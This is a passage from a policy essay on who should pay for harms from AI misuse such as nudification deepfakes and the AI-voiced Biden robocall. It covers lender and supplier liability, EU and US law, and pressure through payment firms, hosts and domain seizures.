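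Pitchford concluded that lenders should be only partly liable, or that the law should require owners to put a minimum amount of their own money into the business. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that he treated the owner's wealth as fixed. A lender that faces liability can look for borrowers rich enough to cover the harm, which removes the conflict between compensating victims and getting owners to take care.

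In Boyer and Laffont's model, the right rule depends on what the lender can see. If it can see both the firm's profits and its precautions, full liability produces the right amount of lending and safety. If profits are hidden, full liability leads to too little lending, so partial liability is better. If precautions are hidden, lenders may not find it worthwhile to reward care even under full liability, and the government might need to combine partial liability with a subsidy. In a reply to his critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that the perverse effect weakens when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power.

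A company that rents out a model can see more than a bank can, because every request passes through its servers. It can notice a customer that uses the model only to undress people in photographs, but it can't see whether the owner of a legal service reads the model's answers before sending them out. Holding suppliers liable is therefore likely to work better against deliberate misuse, which shows up in the requests, than against carelessness after the model has answered.

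### Poor customers and poor providers

Upstream liability works only if the provider can pay. Suppose the legal service bought its AI from a provider with 200 in reachable assets. That provider would expect to lose 5% of 200, or 10, so it could charge 10, while a rich provider has to charge 48. The operator's cost would be 13, compared with the 51 that society bears. Operators with few assets would prefer that provider.

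Boyer and Laffont describe a model by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman in which a market splits between rich and poor firms. Manufacturers sell a dangerous product through retailers, and under extended liability the retailers must pay for accidents if the manufacturer cannot. Rich retailers avoid any manufacturer that also sells to poor ones, since they might have to pay the poor retailers' share. The poor retailers then buy from poor manufacturers, whose prices include little to cover accidents. If production is much cheaper on a large scale, everyone stays with one manufacturer and extended liability works well. With moderate economies of scale, the market can split, and society loses some of the savings from large-scale production.

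Training a leading AI model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, which should keep customers with rich providers. But copying a published model costs almost nothing, so a reseller with rented servers and no savings can offer a capable one. A nudification site that a large provider turns away can use such a reseller instead.

Large companies can also create partners with few assets on purpose. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees in 1973. The small company contaminated its plant and discharged the chemical into a river. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

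Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tried to measure how common such arrangements were. They studied the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when companies faced growing liability for diseases that workers develop long after exposure to a hazard. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%. However, they counted firms and didn't directly trace dangerous tasks from large companies to small ones. The diseases also took decades to appear, by which time a small firm could easily have vanished. A fake nude does harm at once, so it is harder for the firm responsible to disappear in time, though a shell company can do so.

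Later evidence is more mixed. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as more states made polluters strictly liable. After accounting for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, they found that the policy made spills less severe. They also found signs that small firms had taken on riskier work. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

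After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, the United States removed the effective limits on liability for oil spills. Many observers expected the major oil companies to avoid this liability by leaving shipping to operators with one tanker and no other assets. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) cites figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the new law, so the law can't explain the whole increase.

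Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the oil majors carried more of their own crude in American waters after the spill than before it, the opposite of what people had predicted. He attributes this to the risk that a court would make them pay for a contractor's accident. In his numerical example, hiring a contractor with few assets is worthwhile only if the chance of having to cover the contractor's unpaid damages is below 70%. When the damage doubles, the threshold falls to about 57%. A large AI company would make a similar calculation before selling its riskiest services through a poorly funded reseller. If only the reseller could be held liable, the arrangement would be safe for the company and therefore attractive.

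### Two changes in pollution law

American pollution law provides a better test of upstream liability than anything in AI so far, because courts and Congress changed who had to pay while the factories stayed where they were.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Until then, some regional appeals courts had held parents liable quite broadly and others had not. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, controlling for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground. They cut production-related pollution controls, such as modified equipment, by 15–17%, with no detectable change in output. The effect was concentrated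 in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would predict.

A parent company can give its subsidiary orders, but an AI company can't do that to a customer. A bank is a closer comparison, since it can only set conditions and refuse to lend. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) used a change in lenders' liability to test Pitchford's prediction. In 1990, an appeals court covering part of the American South held that a lender could be liable for cleanup costs merely because it was able to influence how its borrower handled waste. Congress overrode that ruling in 1996. If Pitchford was right, pollution in the region should have fallen once lenders faced less liability.

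Bellon found that after the legal change, plants in the affected region increased their on-site pollution by 13.7% compared with plants elsewhere, and were 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule in a given year. They also reduced process-related pollution controls by 36.6%. Production and air pollution not covered by the cleanup law stayed the same, which makes a general economic cause less likely. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt. Lenders had apparently been pushing borrowers to be careful and stopped when they no longer had to. This is one legal change in one region, but it is the most direct evidence available on a company that supplies something essential and has no formal control.

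The lenders' history also shows that a liability rule can discourage oversight. Under the older case law, a bank that supervised its borrower closely risked being treated as an operator of the site. In 1985, one court left Mellon Bank exposed to cleanup costs for that reason, but let off two lenders that had been less involved. An AI company liable only for misuse it knew about would likewise have a reason not to look for it. A rule that penalises missing safeguards avoids this problem, because ignorance is then no defence.

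### The European ban on nudification systems

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 works roughly that way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added it to the AI Act, forbids companies to market systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also forbids marketing a system meant for something else that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

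The measures might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and giving victims a way to report abuse. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company has to anticipate attempts to get round them, unless they need significant technical modification. It must also respond when people report that a safeguard has failed.

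This second part of the ban is closer to negligence than to strict liability, so even a fairly poor company has a strong reason to comply. But regulators have to decide what counts as adequate while the state of the art changes every few months.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to companies that supply only a model. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only a component of a system. A company that rents an image model to a nudification site could therefore argue that only the site put a system on the market. That argument would not work for a company that offers image editing through its own website or app.

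Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments extended tailored penalty caps to somewhat larger businesses, those with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

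The lower cap sensibly spares hobbyists fines of many millions, but it does little to deter a small, very profitable business. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €70,000. If €600,000 of that turnover is profit, the site could pay the maximum every year and keep €530,000. Because the 7% refers to the previous year's turnover, a literal reading might even put the cap for a company in its first year at zero. Deterring small operators will therefore depend mostly on the authorities' power to order a banned system off the market and on any criminal penalties that EU countries add.

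Large upstream providers face much higher fines. An image company with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of €140 million, which regulators can collect if the company has offices and customers in Europe.

### Grok

The ban followed worldwide outrage over a company that had money and was easy to find, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January 2026 alone, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

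xAI met almost every condition that makes upstream liability attractive. It had trained the model, ran the chatbot and belonged to the same group as X, so no thinly funded operator stood between it and the users. It had billions of dollars from investors, could see the requests, and could change the product for everyone at once. It still released a feature that people could easily abuse.

But xAI had limited reason to expect that it would have to pay. The AI Act did not yet contain the ban, and most victims would have had to sue individually, each over a single image. If victims had won €5,000 for every image, those two days would have cost xAI at least €33.5 million, close to the fixed maximum of the new fine.

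X altered Grok while Ofcom's investigation was still open. The change came much faster than anyone has collected a fine from an offshore website, and it affected every user. The new ban doesn't apply to the images from January 2026. If another large company released a similar feature today, it would have trouble arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

### Damages in Europe and a bill in the United States

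The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, and software, including AI, counts as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive sets out whom a victim can pursue if the obvious defendant is missing. The manufacturer comes first, which for an app usually means its developer. If a defective component caused the harm, the victim can also claim from the component's maker, so an upstream provider may have to pay for a faulty model inside someone else's app. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU become liable. If there is no importer or representative, liability passes to the company that stores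 and ships the product, though software seldom has one. If the victim can't identify any of these, a distributor has to pay unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

Liability moves along this chain when a company is foreign or can't be identified, but not when it is insolvent. A bankrupt start-up in Berlin is still the manufacturer, so its victims can recover in full only if another company is liable for the same harm, such as the developer of a defective model. They can then claim the whole amount from the developer, which can't reduce what it owes by pointing to what somebody else did.

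The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help clients who lost money because a legal service missed a deadline. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude would need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim. She would also have to argue that the tool that made the image was defective even though it worked as its maker intended. She could point out that a product counts as defective if it lacks the safety the law requires, and that the law now bans the tool.

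U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) on 29 September. It would make developers liable for unreasonably dangerous AI products and for failing to take reasonable care in design. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent to receive legal papers before making its system available in the country. That would prevent stalemates like the one in which European regulators left notices for Clearview AI at a consulate. But the agent wouldn't have to hold any of the developer's money, so a victim could start a case more easily but would be no more likely to collect.

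The bill would also make the company that deploys a system liable if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's reach, according to LegisTrack, an unofficial summary. This would help someone injured by a foreign model inside an American company's product, but not someone harmed by an anonymous deployer, as with most nudification sites. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026, eleven months after the senators had sent it to committee.

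### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the abilities that justify making it liable. It can't see what people do with the model, cut anyone off or repair downloaded copies. It usually charges nothing, so it can't add the cost of expected harm to its price. A developer that owed 48 for every careless legal service built on its free model would have to bear the cost itself or stop publishing.

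Before release, a developer can clean the training data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests, but skilled users can undo much of that with further training. The European rules don't require safeguards to withstand significant technical modification, and a developer's duties over later misuse depend partly on how it released the system. A developer would therefore probably be responsible for an image tool that can make fake nudes when first installed, but not for a version that a stranger retrained to do so. The stranger would be breaking the ban, but may be impossible to find.

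The two European laws treat free software differently. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a product is liable as the manufacturer, but if that business is a start-up with no money, the victims again face a defendant that can't pay.

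The developer may also be abroad with no assets in the country where the harm occurs, which would make it as hard to fine as any offshore website. Stricter rules for future releases would not remove the models that people already have. Holding AI suppliers liable can make nudification services less convenient and probably less common, but it can't eliminate them, because an older model may be good enough.

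The burden falls partly on people who have done nothing wrong. The European ban doesn't cover images made with the person's consent, medical uses, clothes try-on apps that expose nothing intimate, or art that doesn't depict a real person realistically. But a company that risks 7% of its turnover for missing a fake nude, and nothing for refusing a swimwear photograph, will set strict filters. Makers of tools for lawful intimate images also need a reliable way to collect proof of consent, so the people in those images have to hand over more personal information.

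Small businesses have a similar problem. A provider that must cover its customers' unpaid damages will prefer customers who can pay damages themselves, and may ask others for financial accounts, audits or a deposit before selling to them. A two-person legal start-up that checks every deadline twice may have no cheap way to prove it, and so may pay as much as a careless rival or get no access.

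## Can payment firms, hosts and carriers stop what fines cannot?

An operator who ignores a fine still needs a domain name, a server and a way to take payments. The companies that provide these can close the operator's account, though liability for model suppliers doesn't cover them because they supply no AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer.

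Kraakman thought the approach was likely to work only under four conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter serious misconduct. Gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to step in. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even though wrongdoers will look for a more willing supplier. Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

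Offshore operators meet the first condition, since few of them pay Ofcom's fines. A company with offices in London doesn't, because Ofcom can make it pay.

The second condition depends on where an intermediary's money comes from. A payment firm has some reason to drop a nudification site, since customers may dispute the charges and a newspaper may name the firm. But many companies earn money from these sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements that Meta had run on Facebook and Instagram for 11 nudification tools since 10 September 2025, bringing the year's total to more than 25,000. X was also selling a blue badge to another such tool.

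On the last two conditions, intermediaries differ a great deal.

| Intermediary | What it can see | What happens if it withdraws | How the operator replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks and their banks | Who gets paid, and the declared type of business | Customers can't pay by card | New bank account, in days or weeks |
| Hosts | Files and traffic on their own servers | The site goes offline | New server, often within a day |
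| App stores | The app as submitted for review | New users can't install the app | New developer account and a disguised app |
| Search engines | The site's public pages | New users have trouble finding the site | Advertisements and links on social media |
| Domain registries | The name, and often false owner details | The web address stops working | New name for a few pounds |
| Telephone carriers | Who is calling, how often and from what number | The calls don't connect | Another carrier |

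Losing a service costs an operator more when a replacement takes longer or costs more to get. The nudification site in the earlier example earned £60,000 a year, or about £164 a day. If it loses its domain name and the operator has it back online in two days with a new £10 name, the loss is about £340. It would take 177 such losses a year to wipe out the profit. Now suppose the site loses its card account, and the operator loses 30 days' income (about £4,900), £5,000 kept by the old bank and £2,000 in fees for a new account. Each closure would then cost about £12,000, and five a year would leave the operator with almost nothing.

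### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to voters there. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Insurance Journal reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with AI. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about the calls. Kramer was working for one of Biden's challengers, who disowned the calls. Kramer said he had meant them as a warning about AI.

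The FCC fined the alleged coordinator of the faked Biden robocall $6 million, or about $626 a call. Its chairwoman said anyone who flooded people's phones with such calls should know that "we will find you and you will pay," according to NHPR's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*. New Hampshire also charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, crimes that could have brought decades in prison, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025.

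The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer. He never responded, so the court treated their factual claims as true. Each voter was entitled to $2,500 under federal and state law, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) advised tripling that because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November 2025 the judge ordered him to pay a total of $22,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer said he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

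His refusal doesn't prove he is judgment-proof. He lives in the United States, and the $22,500 is already a judgment debt, so the voters can ask a court to seize his property. The $6 million is much harder to collect, because the Justice Department would first have to sue him for it and he may not have that much. The ban could matter more than either sum, because a judge can jail him for contempt if he breaks it, even if he has no money.

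Kramer couldn't have reached thousands of voters without help. He hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, which used another company, Life Corporation, to send the calls through Lingo Telecom, a Texas carrier. American carriers have to grade the internet-based calls they put onto the network so that other carriers know how far to trust the caller ID. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't established a link to the number, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller.

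Lingo gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo relied on Life Corporation's written promise to check the numbers, its own earlier research into the company, and their 16 years of doing business together. Lingo did not itself check whether Life Corporation's customers had any right to use the number.

Sixteen days after the calls, the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying such traffic, and in May it proposed a $2 million fine. In August Lingo settled for $1 million, payable in four instalments according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom enters consent decree over use of AI*. It also agreed to appoint a senior compliance officer and to verify what its customers, and the companies that pass calls to it, say about themselves. Any breach of the agreement counts as a separate violation. The FCC had a much better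 chance of collecting from Lingo than from Kramer, because a carrier that defies the FCC puts its whole business at risk.

Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting took on more demanding duties when they settled with the voters. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires them to get a signed statement for every number a customer wants to display and to have an employee listen to each recording before the calls go out. If the number is false or the message intimidates voters, they must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the customer in future and tell the authorities. Kramer could have signed a false statement, but an employee who heard the president's voice telling Democrats not to vote would probably have questioned the recording.

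FCC commissioner Nathan Simington had doubts about punishing Lingo. The FCC had never set formal standards for checking customers, and he wrote that "Lingo probably complied with industry standards," according to CyberScoop. He accepted the proposed fine but wanted the FCC to write proper rules. Carriers can't aim for a standard of care that nobody has defined, and those that fear any mistake may drop their smaller customers.

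The FCC reports far better results from cutting off robocalls than it has had from fining robocallers. When it proposed the Lingo fine, the FCC (2024) said its actions against active campaigns had produced a 99% drop in car-warranty robocalls and an 88% drop in student-loan robocalls from one month to the next. These are the agency's own figures, and they cover particular scripts, so a caller who switched from car warranties to health insurance would count towards the 99% drop.

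### What spam sellers needed most

In 2011 a team of computer scientists worked out which suppliers the spam trade depended on most. They bought drugs, herbal remedies, fake watches and pirated software from sites advertised in spam, and traced the banks that took the money. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases that yielded bank details. The team estimated that three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam it had collected.

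Other services were also concentrated, though less so. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domain names. But a seller who lost a name could buy another for under a dollar, and could choose from thousands of hosts. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept the business. The team kept buying for four months, and many sellers changed banks in that time. Nearly all moved to banks already among the 13, and the team found only one new bank.

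A second study, published in 2012, shows what happened when the owners of copied brands used this weakness. Over about two years, the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales networks, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. Meanwhile, the brand owners had begun making their own test purchases to find out which bank account received the money. They could then complain to the card network, whose contracts forbid banks to serve such sellers. In nearly all cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

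Most sellers survived complaints by switching banks. After complaints about 48 accounts, the next successful purchase went through a different bank in 69% of cases and the same bank in 10%, while the other 21% had no later successful purchase. Among 185 accounts that closed without a complaint, 18% had no later successful purchase, so by this measure complaints put hardly any sellers out of business. But complaints did make staying in business expensive, because banks hold back part of a seller's income to cover refunds. The researchers reported that a seller forced to leave a bank could often lose more than $1 million of that money.

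The results were much better for software than for drugs. A large manufacturer complained about every network selling its programs and pursued each new account as it appeared. After complaints, no further purchases succeeded through six of the 16 software accounts, compared with four of the 32 drug accounts. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support them. One network told its salespeople that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian forum wrote that the sun was setting on the trade, and a week later reported that all the software networks had shut.

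The remaining sellers adapted. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products. The manufacturer then had no standing to complain, and the networks kept their banks. By the end of the study, about 70% of drug sales went through under a false description, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded a photograph of the buyer's identity card to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One salesperson said only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment companies that shared blacklists of suspected investigators and had built systems to reject test purchases but accept ordinary orders.

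Sellers can also stop taking cards, but their customers may not follow. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal accounts, vDOS turned to Bitcoin. Customers who had been paying by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. vDOS kept going until someone hacked it and the authorities arrested its operators.

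### The suppliers of nudification sites

Nudification sites depend on a few large companies too. In Mantzarlis's sample of 85 sites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 53 let visitors log in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase, Telegram or the payment company Mercuryo, either directly or through the go-between Luxury Fintech. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that a fairly small number of connected groups run many of the sites, with shared hosting and branding. An intermediary that identifies one site may therefore be able to find its sister sites.

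Some of the detection would be easy. ISD, a research institute that studies online extremism and abuse, found over 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools that Meta had shown to UK users between April and July 2025. Software can recognise an exact copy of an advertisement that Meta has already removed. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that ISD's researchers found such tools through simple searches on Google and Bing, so search engines would have little trouble finding them either. The 31 sites in that research drew 21 million visits a month.

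Tracing payments should also be easier than it was for drugs. According to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, the sites sell monthly subscriptions or coins that customers exchange for images. An investigator can buy coins and see which bank account receives the money without uploading a photograph.

But the sites can take a form of payment that the spam sellers could not. Most of the nudification bots on Telegram, and some of the websites, accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's App Store and Google Play. Someone who would never learn to use Bitcoin can buy Stars on a phone in a minute, and Apple or Google sees only a payment to Telegram. Closing the sites' card accounts may therefore achieve less than the vDOS case suggests, unless Telegram also stops the bots from accepting Stars.

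No one has yet put nudification sites under the kind of sustained pressure that the software manufacturer applied, so we can only guess how well it would work. Light pressure has achieved little. The ten leading sites that Indicator tracks had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

### Closures and seizures

The biggest closure so far came when a supplier stopped serving MrDeepfakes, the site where Anthony Rotondo posted his images. The supplier's identity and reasons are unknown. The site had over 650,000 users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). A notice posted on its homepage on 5 May 2025, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, that data loss had made it impossible to continue, and that the site would not relaunch.

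The lost data may have mattered as much as the lost supplier, since a site with a good backup could have moved to another host. The operators may also have been prompted to stop by the Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed a week earlier and which made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent.

People who want such images can go elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) described 4chan as a primary venue for sharing AI-made nudes and the means to make them. Some users posted links to nudification services, apparently to attract new customers. Nobody has shown that these people came from MrDeepfakes, but its closure did not end the trade.

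American authorities have since begun seizing domain names, which are among the few assets of an offshore site that a court can often reach. An American company keeps the master list of every address ending in .com, so a US judge can have one redirected even if the owner is in France and the server is in a third country. The name may be worth very little, but the site loses the address its visitors know.

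In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized CFake.com and SOCFake.com under federal court warrants. Prosecutors called it the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators had counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on CFake, which had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. Italian police had alerted both countries, and French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run the site.

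Three months later, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg seized 12 more domain names. Ali (2026), in *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, reports about 1,200 victims, most of them public figures, and says the office will watch for the same sites under new names. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reported the next day that the sites were offline. Bragg would not say whether he planned to charge anyone.

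Both seizures are too recent to show a lasting effect, and no one has published figures on where the visitors went. CFake seems less likely to return than the Manhattan sites, because police have arrested one of the people suspected of running it. The owners of the other 12 sites may still be free and have their files and customer lists, and they could register a new web address for a few pounds.

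### Business disruption measures

The Online Safety Act gives British courts a more general power. Ofcom can apply to them for two kinds of order, called business disruption measures. One makes suppliers, such as payment firms, advertisers and search engines, withdraw from a service. The other makes internet providers or app stores block access to it from the UK, and is for cases where cutting off suppliers would not be enough to prevent significant harm.

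Ofcom must satisfy the court that the provider has broken one of its duties and is still doing so, and that an order would be proportionate to the risk of harm to people in the UK. An unpaid fine is therefore not enough to obtain an order once a site has added age checks or geo-blocked the UK.

Ofcom can also ask for an interim order before it finishes an investigation. It has to show that the provider is probably in breach and that the harm is too serious for Ofcom to wait. Griffiths told the Lords committee that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order, which largely defeats the purpose. In his October letter he suggested letting Ofcom apply in urgent cases as soon as it has grounds to suspect a breach.

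He also wanted the law to make clear that one order can expand to cover copies of a site under new names. Ofcom could then add each new address without a fresh hearing, which would address the weakness of domain seizures. Because any court process is slow, he raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself order a provider to act in an emergency. That power would apply to the provider, not its suppliers, so an operator who already ignores Ofcom could ignore it too. These proposals were in addition to his requests for orders over unpaid fines and against geo-blocked sites.

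Ofcom does not appear to have obtained a business disruption order of any kind by early December 2026. The threat of one may already have influenced companies such as AVS, but it will weaken if Ofcom never carries it out. The first case will show how the courts judge proportionality and how quickly a payment firm can cut off a site that trades under a dozen names.

### California's AB 621

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, instead lets people who appear in sexual deepfakes sue both those directly responsible and anyone who knowingly helps to make or distribute them. Courts can award up to $250,000 if the defendant acted maliciously, and public prosecutors can bring cases too. If a supplier receives good evidence that it is keeping a deepfake pornography service running and doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is liable.

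A British payment firm doesn't have to act until a judge orders it to, whereas under California's AB 621 the firm itself must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to cut off a customer. AB 621 should therefore work faster, since a victim can send the evidence without waiting for a regulator to investigate, but no judge reviews the case before the firm cuts the customer off.

AB 621 can also reach further than the British law. A block by British internet providers, like a geo-block, leaves the site running in other countries, but if a host closes a site's account because of AB 621, the site goes down everywhere, at least until it moves to another host. Google, Apple, Meta, Cloudflare and Visa are all based in California, so a state law can affect much of the world's nudification trade.

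California's AB 621 could still fail in court. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from most liability for what other people publish through them, and a host would probably argue that it overrides AB 621. A payment firm might find that argument harder to make, because it publishes nothing. In the first year of such a law, suppliers also have few decided cases to help them judge what counts as sufficient evidence.

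### Lawful businesses and small suppliers

An intermediary may lose far more by keeping an unlawful customer than by dropping a lawful one. Suppose a payment firm earns £200 a year from a small merchant and would have to pay £50,000 if the merchant turned out to be running a nudification site. The firm does better to close the account if it thinks there is more than a 0.4% chance that the merchant is running one. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 merchants it drops could be innocent.

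Automated checks don't solve the problem, because unlawful sites are rare. If 100 of a firm's million merchants are nudification sites, a check that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will flag 95 nudification sites and about 5,000 other merchants. The firm then has to review the flagged accounts by hand or close them all.

*Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps freeze sex workers' money or ban them whether or not the service they sell is legal, and that American law doesn't require the apps to do so. Banks close their accounts and often keep the money in them. Nobody outside the payment companies knows exactly what triggers a closure, so the people affected can't easily avoid one or show that it was a mistake. A broad new duty to keep out sexual deepfakes would probably hurt the same people, including some who sell only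 pictures of themselves.

This is private censorship in the sense that a company decides what people may sell or publish, with no hearing and often no explanation. The British system is better in this respect because a judge decides first. AB 621 reduces the risk by making suppliers act on evidence about a particular customer, which is much safer than making them search all their customers. But a rival or an angry viewer could send false evidence against a lawful site, and a cautious supplier might not check it carefully. Requiring suppliers to explain account closures to customers and hear appeals would help at fairly low cost.

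Whether a supplier can afford to check its customers depends on how much it earns from each one. Suppose that a check takes 15 minutes and costs £5. A bank that earns £500 a year from each merchant can easily afford it. A small host that charges £3 a month would spend about a seventh of the customer's annual fee, and a host that offers free websites would have no fee to cover it. If they had to check everyone, small hosts might close or sell to larger ones, which can spread the cost of software and lawyers over millions of customers. A duty to check only after a complaint is much easier for small hosts to meet, since most will receive very few complaints.

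### Intermediaries abroad

Some intermediaries are as hard to reach as the operators. The three banks that handled payments for most of the spam trade were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, where it wasn't clear that the sales were illegal. A host that advertises that it ignores complaints can charge a nudification site extra and ignore Ofcom as easily as the site does.

Payments offer a way round this because every card purchase also involves the customer's bank. The 2011 researchers suggested that American banks could refuse to complete certain kinds of online payment to the foreign banks that served spam sellers. A few test purchases would keep the list of those foreign banks up to date, and the American banks could add a name to it faster than a seller could find a new bank. American card issuers already did something similar with online gambling. The banks would have to limit refusals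 to particular types of sale to avoid harming a foreign bank's lawful merchants.

The same reasoning applies to Telegram, which is based in Dubai. British and Californian courts cannot easily make it remove a nudification bot. But Telegram sells Stars through the app stores, and Apple and Google could each allow those sales only if Telegram stops the bots from accepting Stars. Neither company has much reason to demand this on its own, since app stores normally take a commission on in-app purchases.

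## Would money posted in advance solve the problem?

Banks that process card payments often hold back part of a merchant's income to cover refunds, so they don't have to recover the money from the merchant later. A regulator could similarly require a bond, which is money an operator deposits, or gets someone to guarantee, before it starts trading. The operator loses the money if it causes harm or breaks the rules.

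An authority that holds a bond already has the money when a case begins, whereas Ofcom fines a company and then looks for its assets. The bond removes two of the six steps in collecting a fine, the search for assets and the request to a foreign court. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the share of fines collected rises from about a quarter to 41%. If the paperwork for the bond also gives the authority a reliable name and address, the share rises to 64%.

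Governments use three versions of this idea. Under a minimum-asset rule, a company may trade only if its assets are worth at least a set amount. The company keeps the assets, so it may be able to spend them or move them abroad after the authority checks. With a cash bond, the company hands money to the authority or locks it in an account that only the authority can release. With a surety bond, the company pays a yearly premium to a guarantor (the surety). If the company forfeits the bond, the surety pays the authority and then tries to recover the money from the company. A letter of credit works much like a surety bond, except that a bank makes the promise.

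### When an asset requirement helps

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds an asset requirement to Shavell's earlier model. In this model, the state can see what people own, but not how careful they are or how much they gain from an activity, so it can only exclude people who own too little. The rule can help because those people take the least care and have the least reason to stay out of the activity, as Shavell's 1986 paper showed.

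But the rule also excludes poor people whose activity would be worth having. Shavell found that some requirement is worthwhile only if

E(g) < p(0)h

A very low requirement excludes only people who own almost nothing. Those people take no care, so each of them does expected harm of p(0)h, where p(0) is the chance of an accident without care and h is the harm. Excluding them helps if their average gain from the activity, E(g), is less than p(0)h.

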